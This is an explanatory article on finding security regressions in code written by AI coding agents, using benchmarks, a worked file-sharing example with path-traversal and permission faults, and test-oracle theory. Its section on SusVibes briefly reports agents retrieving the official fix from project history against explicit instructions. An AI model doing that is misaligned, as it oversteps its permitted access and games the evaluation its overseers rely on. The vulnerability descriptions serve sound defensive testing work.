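# Finding security regressions in AI-written code with property-based, metamorphic and differential testing

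## What a security regression is and why ordinary tests miss it

A security regression is a change that makes a program allow something harmful that it previously refused or that its security policy forbids. For example, an update is a security regression if it lets strangers open a private file that a web service previously blocked them from opening. The policy criterion is needed for new code. If someone adds a download feature to a service that never had one, there is no earlier refusal to compare with, but the policy on who may see which file still applies.

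Programmers have long guarded against such changes by reviewing and testing code. More and more code now comes from coding agents, AI models that read and edit files and run commands to complete a programming task. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how users usually state what the software should do and leave the agent to decide everything else, including security questions that nobody raised, such as how to treat untrusted input. Users then check that the feature works but rarely read the code, so they rely heavily on tests to catch security regressions.

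Most projects rely on a fixed test suite, a list of tests written in advance, each with one chosen input and one expected result. A test of a sorting function might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the observed behaviour is acceptable. In a fixed suite, the oracle is usually a plain comparison with the expected result, but some other kinds of oracle don't need an expected result.

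Security people also share a standard numbered list of kinds of software weakness, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Entry 22, *CWE-22*, is path traversal, where a program lets a file name point outside the folder it should stay in. A CVE number looks similar, but it identifies one vulnerability in a particular product rather than a kind of weakness.

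### Three events that share a name

People use "security regression" for three events: an edit weakens an existing protection, a vulnerability comes back after being fixed, or a newer AI model writes less secure code than its predecessor.

In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied weakened protections in infrastructure code, the text files companies use to set up cloud servers and storage. A model wrote the files, and a static analyser, which looks for vulnerabilities in code without running it, checked them. The model then used the analyser's findings to try to repair the files, for up to five rounds. Agyekum and Santos counted a regression whenever a security check passed before a round and failed after it.

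Regressions can be counted in more than one way because a single check can apply to several resources. Suppose two storage buckets both pass the encryption check, and after a repair one of them fails. An inclusive count calls this a regression, but a strict count doesn't, because it requires the check to pass on every resource before the repair and fail on every one after. The inclusive count also flags a pair of buckets where one passed and the other failed all along, even though nothing got worse. Agyekum and Santos found regressions in 13.8% of scenarios on the inclusive count and 3.3% on the strict one, and they consider the strict figure the defensible one. Since an attacker needs only one unprotected bucket, 3.3% is better treated as a minimum, with the true rate between the two figures. The models tested date from late 2024, so neither figure is strong evidence about current models.

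The most common cause they found is more likely to carry over to ordinary code. On the inclusive count, 79% of regressions came with restructuring, where the model added, removed or rearranged whole resources while repairing something else. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) describes similar behaviour in coding agents, which mix refactoring (rearranging code without meaning to change its behaviour) into bug fixes. Under its criteria, refactoring that the fix does not need should be removed, even when it is safe. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) describes a different defence, which marks security-critical code as "anchors" and guards it against accidental deletion or alteration during later edits. It first looks for telltale names, such as function names that begin with "validate" or "sanitize", then analyses how data flows through the program, because names alone can miss important checks.

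In its narrowest sense, a security regression is the return of an old vulnerability, which is also the sense closest to how programmers use "regression" elsewhere. *The regreSSHion Bug*, by the security company Qualys, defines it as a once-fixed flaw that reappears in a later release, typically because an update reintroduces it by accident. In July 2024 Qualys announced such a flaw in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines. NVD's *CVE-2024-6387* (2024) describes it as a security regression of CVE-2006-5051, a vulnerability from eighteen years earlier. When a client connects and fails to log in within a time limit, 120 seconds by default, an alarm interrupts the server, and the code handling the alarm calls functions that are unsafe to call at that moment. An attacker who gets the timing right can take full control of the machine without a password.

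The usual remedy is to add a test for each vulnerability when fixing it, and to keep running that test from then on. This works well when a single known input triggers the flaw, but less well when the flaw depends on timing, as the OpenSSH bug does. One run of a test for that bug could easily pass on a vulnerable server.

When a newer model writes worse code, no existing program has changed. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, gave the same 119 programming tasks to 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases in each family. In every family, the newest flagship model produced more code that both worked and passed the security tests than the first flagship. But GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's small model of July 2026, wrote less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weakness classes where models did worst.

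One of the reversals occurred on a text-search task. Earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain search for the caller's words, while the newest ones treated those words as a regular expression, a search pattern that in some cases takes an enormous amount of time to match. The newer code is more capable, but it lets an attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text tie up the machine. Several of the classes include only one or two tasks, so these results describe particular tasks more than they measure a whole class.

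The three events call for somewhat different comparisons. Testers can find a weakened protection by comparing the program before and after an edit, and a returned vulnerability by checking the program against the history of past repairs. To find out whether a new model is a step backwards, they have to give the old and new models the same requests and test the code each one writes. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore advise developers to rerun their security checks whenever they switch models.

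### Wanted behaviour and forbidden behaviour

Functional tests check that code does what is wanted, but security requires that it do nothing unwanted on any input. Wu and colleagues give the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside the importer's own directory. The importer rightly passes every test that uses an ordinary archive.

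The difference is easy to state in symbols. Let *f* be the program and let *X* be the set of all inputs it could receive. A functional suite of *n* tests establishes that

*f*(*x*₁) = *y*₁, *f*(*x*₂) = *y*₂, …, *f*(*x*ₙ) = *y*ₙ.

A security requirement has the form

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is not in *H*(*x*),

where *H*(*x*) is the set of outcomes that the policy forbids for that input. The *n* tests settle *n* cases of the second statement at best, and a single counterexample anywhere in *X* makes it false. Trying everything is out of the question. If a program accepts file names of exactly twenty characters from an alphabet of forty, there are already about 10³² of them. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, make the same point in general terms: a test of a statement about all inputs can only approximate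 it, by checking a sample.

Tests built from typical requests show fairly well how a program serves ordinary users. If one request in a billion triggers a bug, most users will never encounter it. But an attacker isn't limited to typical requests, and once they find the one that triggers the bug, they can send it every time.

Functional tests and security tests cannot replace each other. As Wu and colleagues observe, a program that does nothing passes every security test. Working code can also be vulnerable, as each of the 150 vulnerabilities in their benchmark shows. Most of these come from public CVE records, and Wu and colleagues accepted a pair of test suites for each one only if the vulnerable program passed the functional suite and failed the security suite, while the repaired program passed both. Agents often write code that works but is vulnerable. The best of the six agents tested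 passed both suites on only about a quarter of the tasks.

Ordinary tests miss security regressions partly because people request the behavior they want and can leave out what makes it secure. One of the benchmark's tasks asks the agent to write code that runs a command for attaching a disk. The specification covers what the command must do but not how to start it safely, which is where the original vulnerability was. Tests derived from such a specification will have the same gap.

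### A file-reading example

Suppose a service stores each user's files in a folder under /data, so that alice's files are in /data/alice. Users can share individual files with one another. A request consists of the requester, the file's owner and a file name. The service has already confirmed the requester's identity. The policy is that owners may read everything in their own folder, and other people may read exactly the files that the owner has shared with them.

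Version A enforces this policy:

```
read_A(requester, owner, name):
    folder = "/data/" + owner + "/"
    path   = resolve(folder + name)
    if not path.begins_with(folder):
        refuse
    if requester != owner and
       not share_exists(file = path, reader = requester):
        refuse
    return contents(path)
```

The function `resolve` works out the real location of a file. In a file path, ".." means "one folder up", so /data/alice/../bob/plan.txt resolves to /data/bob/plan.txt. Version A correctly resolves the path before checking it, because the unresolved path would begin with /data/alice/ even if it led outside that folder.

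Now suppose that someone asks a coding agent to tidy the function, and the agent produces version B:

```
read_B(requester, owner, name):
    folder = "/data/" + owner
    path   = resolve(folder + "/" + name)
    if not path.begins_with(folder):
        refuse
    if requester != owner and
       not share_exists(owner = owner, reader = requester):
        refuse
    return contents(path)
```

Both refusals have become weaker, but they are still there in the same order, so a reviewer who skims the change could well approve it.

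The prefix fault is in the path check, which in version B only tests whether the resolved path begins with "/data/alice". The path "/data/alice2/notes.txt" passes, so alice can request "../alice2/notes.txt" under her own user name and read another user's notes. If people can choose their own user names, somebody who registers as "a" can read the files of everyone whose name starts with that letter.

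The sharing fault is in the permission check. Version A checks whether the requested file was shared with the requester. Version B checks only whether the owner has shared any file with the requester, so anyone who has received one file from alice can read all of alice's files. The two faults can also be combined. If alice has shared a single report with bob, he can name alice as the owner, request "../alice2/notes.txt", and get a file from alice2, who never shared anything with him.

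The service has a fixed suite of four sensible tests. In these tests, alice has shared only report.txt, and only with bob. The first four rows of the table are the tests, and the last two are requests that nobody thought to include.

| Request | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| alice asks for her own notes.txt | contents | contents |
| mallory, a stranger, asks for alice's notes.txt | refusal | refusal |
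| bob asks for alice's report.txt | contents | contents |
| alice asks for "../../etc/passwd" in her own folder | refusal | refusal |
| alice asks for "../alice2/notes.txt" in her own folder | refusal | **contents** |
| bob asks for alice's notes.txt | refusal | **contents** |

All four tests pass on both versions. Two of them are security tests of a sort, since they expect a refusal, and one of those uses the classic path traversal attack. They miss the faults because the versions differ only for a neighbouring folder with a similar name and for a person who has some access but not to the requested file, and no test covers either case. The path /etc/passwd is so different from the path to alice's folder that a careful comparison and a careless one both reject it. Mallory has no shares and bob asks for the file he may read, so for both of them, looking up shares by file gives the same answer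 as looking them up by owner.

Measuring test coverage would not have helped either, because the four tests run every line of version B and take each "if" in both directions.

The prefix fault was present for about seven years in pip, the standard tool for installing Python packages, in a function that decides whether a file from an archive would land inside the installation folder. *Use os.path.commonpath() instead of commonprefix()* (Larson, 2026) repaired it by comparing paths folder by folder instead of character by character. Like the suite above, the existing tests had tried an easy inside case, "parent/sub", and an easy escape, "parent/../sub", both checked against "parent/". The repair added the pair "parent/child" and "parent/childfoo".

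A person wrote that function in 2019. *Deprecate confusing APIs like "os.path.commonprefix()"* (Larson, 2026) reports that Python's documentation had warned about the character-by-character comparison since 2002. In a 2022 campaign, the security company Trellix proposed more than 61,000 changes to protect other people's projects against path traversal from malicious archives. The protective code contained an almost identical function, apparently copied from pip, so it still allowed some path traversal.

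The harm this fault does depends on what the neighbouring folders hold. The official notice for pip, Larson (2026), in *[CVE-2026-1703] Limited path traversal when installing wheel archives*, rates it as low severity because in typical situations an attacker could not use it to plant or overwrite executable files. In the file service, the neighbouring folders hold other people's documents, which the same fault exposes directly.

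Once a mistake is this well known, tools can search code for its pattern. The static analyser CodeQL has a rule for Java programs, *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, that looks for folder checks lacking the final slash. The sharing fault has no such pattern. Version B's permission check would be correct in a service where sharing always covers a whole folder. It is wrong here because of the sharing policy, which does not appear in version B's code.

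Adding the last two rows of the table to the suite would catch both faults, but only someone who had already thought of those requests would add them. Three methods can find such requests without anyone listing them in advance. Property-based testing checks a rule, such as "nobody receives a file that they neither own nor have a share of", on many generated requests. Metamorphic testing compares related runs: if the service refuses to give mallory alice's notes.txt, it must still refuse after alice shares report.txt with mallory. Differential testing runs versions A and B on the same requests and examines every request on which they disagree.

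## How often AI-written code passes its tests and is still vulnerable

For the Last Secure Code Benchmark, released in October 2026, Wu and colleagues graded every program twice, first on whether it works and then on whether a known attack succeeds against it. The benchmark has 450 tasks, three for each of 150 vulnerabilities from real projects in seven programming languages. The three tasks differ in size. In the smallest, the agent fills in the function that contained the vulnerability. In the middle one, it rewrites whole files, and in the largest, it rebuilds a substantial part of the project, with a median of about 2,500 lines.

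The agent works from a specification that describes what the code must do but doesn't mention security. It can build and run the project, but it has no internet access and can't see the tests used to grade its work. The security tests attack the running program through its normal entry points and check whether the attack causes harm, so code that appears secure but is still exploitable in these ways fails.

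The table gives each agent's joint pass rate, the share of tasks on which its code passes both the functional and security tests. The fourth column gives the share of the 150 vulnerabilities that the agent avoided, with working code, at all three sizes. The last column comes from a rerun with a security reminder.

| Agent's model | Functional tests passed | Joint pass rate | Secured at all three sizes | Joint pass rate with reminder |
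|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% | not run |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% | not run |

Most of the code passes its functional tests but is still vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of solutions that passed both the functional and security tests, yet 297 of its 410 working solutions failed the security tests. Models that did well on the functional tests did not reliably write secure code. Kimi-K3 passed the functional tests most often but had the lowest rate of passing both.

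An agent that avoided a vulnerability at one size did not always avoid it at another. Claude Fable 5 avoided 57 of the vulnerabilities at least once but only 18 at all three sizes. Each agent had one attempt per task, so some of this inconsistency is probably due to chance.

These percentages don't estimate how much AI-written code is vulnerable in general. Every task covers a spot in the code where someone had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured large fixes in large projects when choosing the public vulnerabilities. Everyday programming involves fewer places where such mistakes are likely. But code that passes has only been shown to resist the attacks in the test suite, and may have other vulnerabilities.

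Several members of the team work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max was one of the six models and also helped write the tests and specifications. It came third, so there is no sign that this gave it much advantage.

### What a reminder changes

To test whether the agents write insecure code because nobody asks for secure code, Wu and colleagues reran four of them on all 450 tasks with one extra sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The joint pass rate rose by 21.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Sol, 16.9 for GLM-5.3 and 15.6 for Qwen3.8-Max, but by only 1.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The functional pass rate changed by at most 3.2 points for any of the four.

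For three of the four models, then, much of the problem is that they can write secure code but don't do so unprompted. The reminder is therefore worth adding, since it takes almost no effort. But even with it, GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of the four, failed on more than half of the tasks. Weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data a reply may reveal, hardly improved, since a reminder can't supply the missing policy.

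### Thirty-three checks and no attack

Agents also test their own work, but one case from the benchmark illustrates how little that can help. The task was to rewrite a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. The settings are in YAML, a plain-text format, and the specification required the service to parse each file but let the agent decide how the parser was configured. By default, the Java parsing library lets a YAML file name a Java class and then creates an object of that class. With this default, an attacker can make the server create files by uploading a YAML file that names a file-writing class.

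Kimi-K3 used the default settings. It then wrote and ran 27 checks and found that its code reported success with zero entries, instead of an error, when given a corrupt archive. It fixed this, extended its checks to 33 and submitted the code once they all passed. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. On the same task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the library's restricted parser, which rejects such files, and passed every test.

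The agent's 33 checks were quite thorough and even included a damaged archive, but none used a file built to do harm. More checks of the same kind would have passed too. Wu and colleagues picked this single case as an illustration, but it fits their security experts' audit of 20 of Kimi-K3's failed attempts, which found that the model tended to treat the specification as complete and to add no defences beyond those specified.

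### Repairs that pass and leave a hole

Agents can also fail in this way when the task is specifically to make code secure. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) at Tampere University in Finland, in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran 150 tasks through seven agent frameworks, the software that lets a model plan, edit files and run commands. Each task was to produce a secure version of insecure Python code. The researchers searched the 1,030 usable runs for silent failures, meaning code that passes the available functional checks but is still insecure.

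The code was screened with Bandit, a static analyser for Python, and with a heuristic score that rises when, for example, input from a web request appears in the same code as a call that runs system commands. The screening flagged 252 runs, and manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures, including 39 with a real but incomplete defence.

In 48.2% of the confirmed cases the failure was an omission, meaning the necessary protection was missing. One agent had to repair code that built a system command out of outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the tests passed because they used only harmless input. Another 30.6% were introductions, where the repair created a new vulnerability, such as a hard-coded secret key. The remaining 21.2% were inadequate defences that an attacker could get around. One of these compared file paths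 as strings, a fault much like the prefix fault in version B of the file service.

All seven frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the study is better evidence about the forms that silent failures take than about how often current agents produce them. Dividing 170 by 1,030 gives 16.5%, but this isn't a prevalence rate, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the later tasks to find more examples of particular patterns, and nobody reviewed the runs that the screening had not flagged. The screening looks for suspicious code patterns, so it would probably miss a fault like the sharing fault in version B, which has none.

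Some of the frameworks use one instance of the model as a reviewer. In these frameworks' three most common failure patterns, the reviewer let the flaw through. This is weaker evidence against the reviewers than it seems, because the sample excludes any flaw that the reviewer caught and the agent then fixed.

### Changes to existing code

To measure regressions directly, a tester needs the program as it was just before a vulnerability appeared. For *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) recovered such versions of C and C++ programs with memory-safety errors, where a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. They traced each vulnerability to the change that seemed to have introduced it, then ran a program that triggers the flaw on the versions before and after that change. They kept a case only if this triggered the flaw in the later version but not the earlier one. This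 and further quality checks reduced 4,993 known vulnerabilities to 105 tasks from 41 projects.

The agent receives the earlier version of the code and a description of the change the human developer then made. Its code counts as correct if it gives the same results as the developer's code on the project's tests. It counts as vulnerable if the triggering program still triggers the vulnerability, and as suspicious if a static analyser raises an alarm that it didn't raise before the change.

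The best combination, the agent SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct code on 46.7% of the tasks and code that was both correct and secure on 23.8%. So about half of its working changes were vulnerable or suspicious. The suspicious label is weaker evidence, since 49.6% of the 120 flagged programs that Chen and colleagues examined by hand were harmless. By design, every task is one where the original developer introduced a vulnerability. An agent that avoids some of these vulnerabilities has done better than those developers did on the same tasks, but it isn't necessarily safer than developers in general.

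SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests in Python projects, starts later in a project's history. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, took the version just before a vulnerability was fixed, removed the whole feature that contained it, and had agents write the feature again. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code on 57% of the tasks but secure code on only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable. The projects' developers added most of the security tests when they fixed the flaws. Since such tests can be tied too closely to one fix, Zhao and colleagues reviewed them all by hand and rewrote some. When they told agents which weaknesses to avoid, security improved but functional correctness fell by 7 points. There was no such drop in the reminder runs on the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

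Newer agents have scored much higher on SusVibes for functionality than for security. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (2026), which reports a rerun of the benchmark by the security company Endor Labs, lists GPT-5.4 at 62.6% functional and 17.3% secure, and Claude Opus 4.6, in the coding tool Cursor, at 84.4% functional and 7.8% secure. Endor Labs also caught agents retrieving the official fix from the project's version history, against explicit instructions, and added a safeguard that detects this and corrects the scores.

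All these tasks involve code where someone once made a security mistake. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) studied a more ordinary mix of work using SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and other requests from Python projects. They ran three static analysers on the changed files before and after each patch and discarded any findings that predated the patch. They kept findings only in files that at least two analysers flagged, and a person then inspected each one.

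On roughly 21,000 issues, Meta's Llama 3.3 introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, while the human developers who had resolved the same issues introduced 12. When asked in one case for stronger password protection, the model added a check based on MD5, an outdated method that makes stolen passwords far easier to crack. On a smaller set of 2,294 issues, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three vulnerabilities and the developers two, too few to show a difference between them. Four agent frameworks each introduced between 2 and 44 vulnerabilities on the same set, and 35 of the 44 came from three issues.

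The 135 vulnerabilities affected about 0.6% of the issues, far below the failure rates above. Most bug reports probably involve nothing an attacker could use, and the strict filter must also discard some real vulnerabilities. Sajadi and colleagues counted vulnerabilities whether or not the patch fixed the bug, so their figures aren't limited to code that passes its tests.

In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) used a simpler measure, how often an agent's change breaks a test that used to pass. They gave 100 SWE-bench issues to Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model compressed to run on consumer hardware. It produced 86 patches, which broke 562 of 9,245 previously passing tests, or 6.08%. Two patches caused 402 of those failures, so the share of patches that broke at least one test, 30.2%, is more informative. Telling the agent to write tests first raised the share of broken tests to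 9.94%. Also giving it a list of the existing tests most at risk lowered that share to 1.82%, although about a third of the patches still broke at least one test.

These are functional regressions, and a stronger agent would probably cause fewer. They matter for security because an agent that accidentally changes tested behaviour presumably also changes untested behaviour, and the tests won't detect those changes.

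### Figures from companies that sell security tools

Veracode, which sells software that scans code for vulnerabilities, has repeatedly tested AI models on a fixed set of tasks since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 short tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of weakness. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that describes it but doesn't mention security, and Veracode uses its own static analyser to judge whether the result is secure. Veracode also reports whether the code is valid in its language, but not whether it works as intended, so the security figures may include code that would fail functional tests.

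The average security pass rate was 55% in that spring edition. In July it was 56%, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%. In late October, Veracode (2026) reported the first meaningful gain since the series began, to an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Vonk (2026) adds in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that the weakest of the 18 models in the October edition scored between 44% and 50%, and that nearly all of the gain came from one kind of flaw.

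The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. Veracode says the July average covers more than 100 models tested over four years, while the October edition covers 18, so part of the rise may come from the change in models. The October announcement also gives the previous record as 68%, although the spring edition had reported 70% to 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models.

Veracode has an interest in the result because it sells the type of scan that the spring edition recommends making mandatory. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check how many of the analyser's alarms are false or how many flaws it misses.

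Checkmarx, another seller of security tools, funded a study by Ilya Kabanov, published in July 2026. Checkmarx said it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*). Kabanov tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks, SusVibes and CyberSecEval. SusVibes judges code by running security tests, while the published version of CyberSecEval scans short pieces of code with a static analyser.

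The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, and 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was about. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* gives the second range as a share of the working code, not of all answers. Because about nine in ten answers worked, the two readings differ by only three or four points.

Kabanov also tested several remedies. A prompt to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 points on the SusVibes tasks, far less than the reminder added for three of the four models on the Last Secure Code Benchmark. The models, tasks and wording all differed, so neither result reliably predicts what a reminder will do elsewhere. When the model first had to write a threat model, an account of how someone might attack the code, 43% to 49% of its answers were both working and secure. A separate security review afterwards raised that share to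 between 47% and 56%, and the extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. In several cases the model's plan included the right defence but its code left it out.

The company's commercial interest in selling security checks is unlikely to explain its finding that AI-written code needs them separately. The academic benchmarks, which attack the running code, show a gap of similar size.

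### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

Very different figures can correctly summarize the same results. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Claude Fable 5 produced working, secure code for 25% of the tasks and working but vulnerable code for 66%, so 72% of its working code was vulnerable. Studies also differ in their tasks and in how they define "insecure".

| Study | Starting point | What counts as insecure | Regression or level |
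|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Project with the vulnerable code removed | A known attack succeeds | Level |
| Zhao and colleagues | Project with the vulnerable feature removed | Tests based on the later fix fail | Level |
| Chen and colleagues | Project just before the vulnerability appeared | The flaw can be triggered, or an analyser raises a new alarm | Regression |
| Sajadi and colleagues | Project with an open issue | Two analysers flag a file and a person confirms a new flaw | Regression |
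| Bai and colleagues | Insecure code to repair | An analyser or score flags it and a person confirms | Regression for introductions only |
| Alonso and colleagues | Project with an open issue | Not measured; they count broken tests | Functional regression |
| Veracode | A comment describing a function | The company's own analyser raises an alarm | Level |
| Kabanov, for Checkmarx | Short code tasks and SusVibes projects | The flaw the task targets is present | Level |

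A level is the share of code that is insecure at one moment. It can be very high even if nothing has got worse, because in most of these set-ups the agent writes new code. Veracode's series is valuable mainly because it tracks one level across successive models. This is useful however accurate the analyser is, as long as the tasks and the analyser stay the same.

Of the studies that measure security regressions, the one by Chen and colleagues uses a test that triggers the flaw in the running program, but it covers only memory errors in C and C++ and only models from 2025. The study by Sajadi and colleagues covers ordinary maintenance work, but it uses static analysers to select which patches a person reviews. None of these studies measures how often a current agent weakens a working permission check while making a routine change.

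## Deciding what counts as insecure behaviour

The studies compared above differ partly because they use different test oracles. Anyone testing for security regressions also has to choose an oracle, and the choice is harder when a program generates the inputs. In a fixed test suite, somebody has worked out every expected result in advance, which isn't practical for the million file requests a generator can produce overnight.

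Software researchers call this the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker described it in 1982 in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, where she called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if finding the right answer is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. She also noted that testers can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. For example, a computed probability of 1.3 is wrong whatever the true figure is. Many security oracles work this way. A reply to mallory that contains text from alice's private notes is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know what the reply should have been.

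Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), define an oracle as a rule that takes what the tester did and how the program responded, and accepts or rejects the behaviour. The rule may also give no verdict in some cases. The response includes anything observable, such as the running time or the state of a database. To define errors, they imagine a perfect oracle *G* that is always right. Writing *D*(*a*) for "the real oracle accepts behaviour *a*", they call *D*

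sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*), and complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*).

An unsound oracle accepts some bad behaviour, and an incomplete one rejects some good behaviour. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the first error a miss and the second a false alarm. An oracle can avoid every miss by rejecting everything, or every false alarm by accepting everything, so a detection rate means little without the matching false-rejection rate.

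### Where the verdict comes from

Barr and colleagues classify oracles by where the verdict comes from. The last column applies their scheme to version B of the file service, assuming the test includes a request that triggers the fault.

| Kind of oracle | Source of the verdict | Faults it would catch in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal statement of what the program must do | Both, if the statement includes the sharing policy |
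| Derived | Something that already exists, such as an earlier version or the documentation | Both, if version A serves as the reference |
| Implicit | General knowledge, such as that a crash is nearly always a fault | Neither, because version B does not crash |
| Human | A person who examines the behaviour | Both, if the person knows what alice has shared |

Implicit oracles take the least effort to use, because the tester needs to know almost nothing about the program. They are the usual choice in fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs and watches for failures. Sanitizers extend them by adding checks that stop the program when it makes a memory error that might otherwise go unnoticed. But a crash does not always indicate a fault. Barr and colleagues note that crashing can be the desired behaviour in a system built to find crashes. Implicit oracles can also miss insecure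 behaviour. For example, a web service that gives users other people's files usually does so without crashing.

Metamorphic and differential testing, which have their own sections below, both use derived oracles.

### Breaches that leave the output unchanged

Security makes the oracle problem worse in two ways: a breach may not appear in the program's output, and the policy is often unwritten.

*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first. Its benchmark has 307 tasks, each with a written description, functional tests and security tests. In the example, two programs written to the same description receive a path that leads outside the permitted folder. Both return None, Python's value for "nothing", and finish with exit code 0, which signals a normal ending. The secure program rejected the path before touching any file. The vulnerable one opened the file and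 then failed, although the caption says only that it attempted access. An oracle that compares outputs would accept both programs, because the difference appears only in the execution trace, a record of what the program did as it ran.

The second program broke the rule if the rule is "no file outside the folder is opened", but not if it is "no file outside the folder is returned", since the attacker received nothing. The program is still dangerous, because it might well return the full contents of a file it could process without failing.

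A tester can deal with this by recording every file the program opens, or by planting a file outside the folder, in the format the program expects, with a random marker in it. If the marker appears in the output, the tester can see the breach there. The planted file is often the better choice because it demonstrates the harm directly and works however the program reads files. It misses a program that opens the file but never returns its contents, so a strict policy needs both checks.

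Patir and colleagues answer the objection that "secure" means nothing until someone says how the program will be used. Each of their tests specifies one attack and the outcome it must not achieve. Given the path "../../etc/passwd", one model's program refused immediately, while another's resolved the path and checked that it stayed inside the permitted folder. Both count as secure. A third program joined the requested path to the permitted folder with a Python function that discards the folder when the requested path is absolute, and according to its trace, it listed a system directory. That counts as insecure because the attack succeeded, which would be unacceptable in any deployment.

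This answer works well for path traversal and for most injection attacks, where outside input ends up running as a command. It does not settle the sharing fault, because bob receiving alice's notes.txt is a breach if people share single files but correct if they share whole folders. Reasoning about attacks cannot show which policy applies, so someone has to state it. When testing a change, the requests that the old version refused are a good first draft of the policy, but the old version may contain mistakes, and it has no refusals for a new feature.

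### Rules that a single run cannot settle

Suppose the policy also says that strangers must not learn which files alice has. A coding agent then changes the service to look for a file before checking permission. Mallory now gets "refused" if the file exists and "not found" if it doesn't, so she can discover alice's file names by guessing.

Neither reply is wrong by itself. A service that always answers strangers with "refused" hides whether a file exists, and so does one that always answers "not found". An oracle that judges one run at a time must therefore accept "refused" for an existing file and "not found" for a missing one, because these secure services give those replies. The leaky service only ever responds to strangers in these two ways, so the oracle accepts all of its runs. A longer trace of what mallory sees wouldn't help, because the leak is in the difference between the replies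 she gets.

The leaky service violates noninterference, a requirement that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Two runs that differ only in a secret must look the same to an outsider. Let *P*(*s*, *x*) be the run of a program with secret *s* and the outsider's input *x*, and let *obs* pick out what the outsider can observe. Then

for all *s*, *s*′ and *x*, *obs*(*P*(*s*, *x*)) = *obs*(*P*(*s*′, *x*)).

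In the example, *s* is the list of alice's files, *x* is mallory's request and *obs* gives the reply she sees.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a program satisfies it if all the program's runs are in the set. "Never send mallory the contents of notes.txt" is a trace property. A hyperproperty is a set of trace properties, so whether a program satisfies it depends on the whole set of runs the program can produce. If *T* is that set, the program satisfies a trace property *Q* when *T* ⊆ *Q* and a hyperproperty *H* when *T* ∈ *H*. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and the argument about the two replies shows why no trace property can replace it.

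Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* describes how a secure program can become insecure just by losing some of its possible behaviours. Suppose an old service answers strangers with "refused" or "not found" at random, whether or not the file exists. The agent's new version always returns "refused" for existing files and "not found" for missing ones, which reveals which files exist. A tester who checks each reply against the old version's possible replies will find nothing wrong, because the old version could have given the same reply to the same request.

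A test for noninterference has to compare runs. The tester sets up two copies of the service that are identical except that alice has a file called diary.txt in only one of them. Mallory sends the same request to both, and the test compares everything she receives. A single difference between the replies proves a leak if the secret caused it. Dates and random identifiers also change from run to run, so the tester should fix or remove them before comparing. Response times are harder to handle because they can reveal secrets but also vary for harmless reasons.

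The tester must also vary only what the outsider isn't allowed to learn. Bob is allowed to read report.txt, so the replies he gets should change when its contents change. Without such exceptions, noninterference would forbid all sharing.

### How to write a security oracle

*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) offers a usable procedure for rules about a single harmful effect. Its system turns past vulnerability fixes into training tasks for coding agents, so it needs security tests that can judge programs nobody has seen yet. Each test must expose the vulnerability when it is present, accept any implementation that meets the same security requirement, and give reproducible results that distinguish a real failure from a broken test environment.

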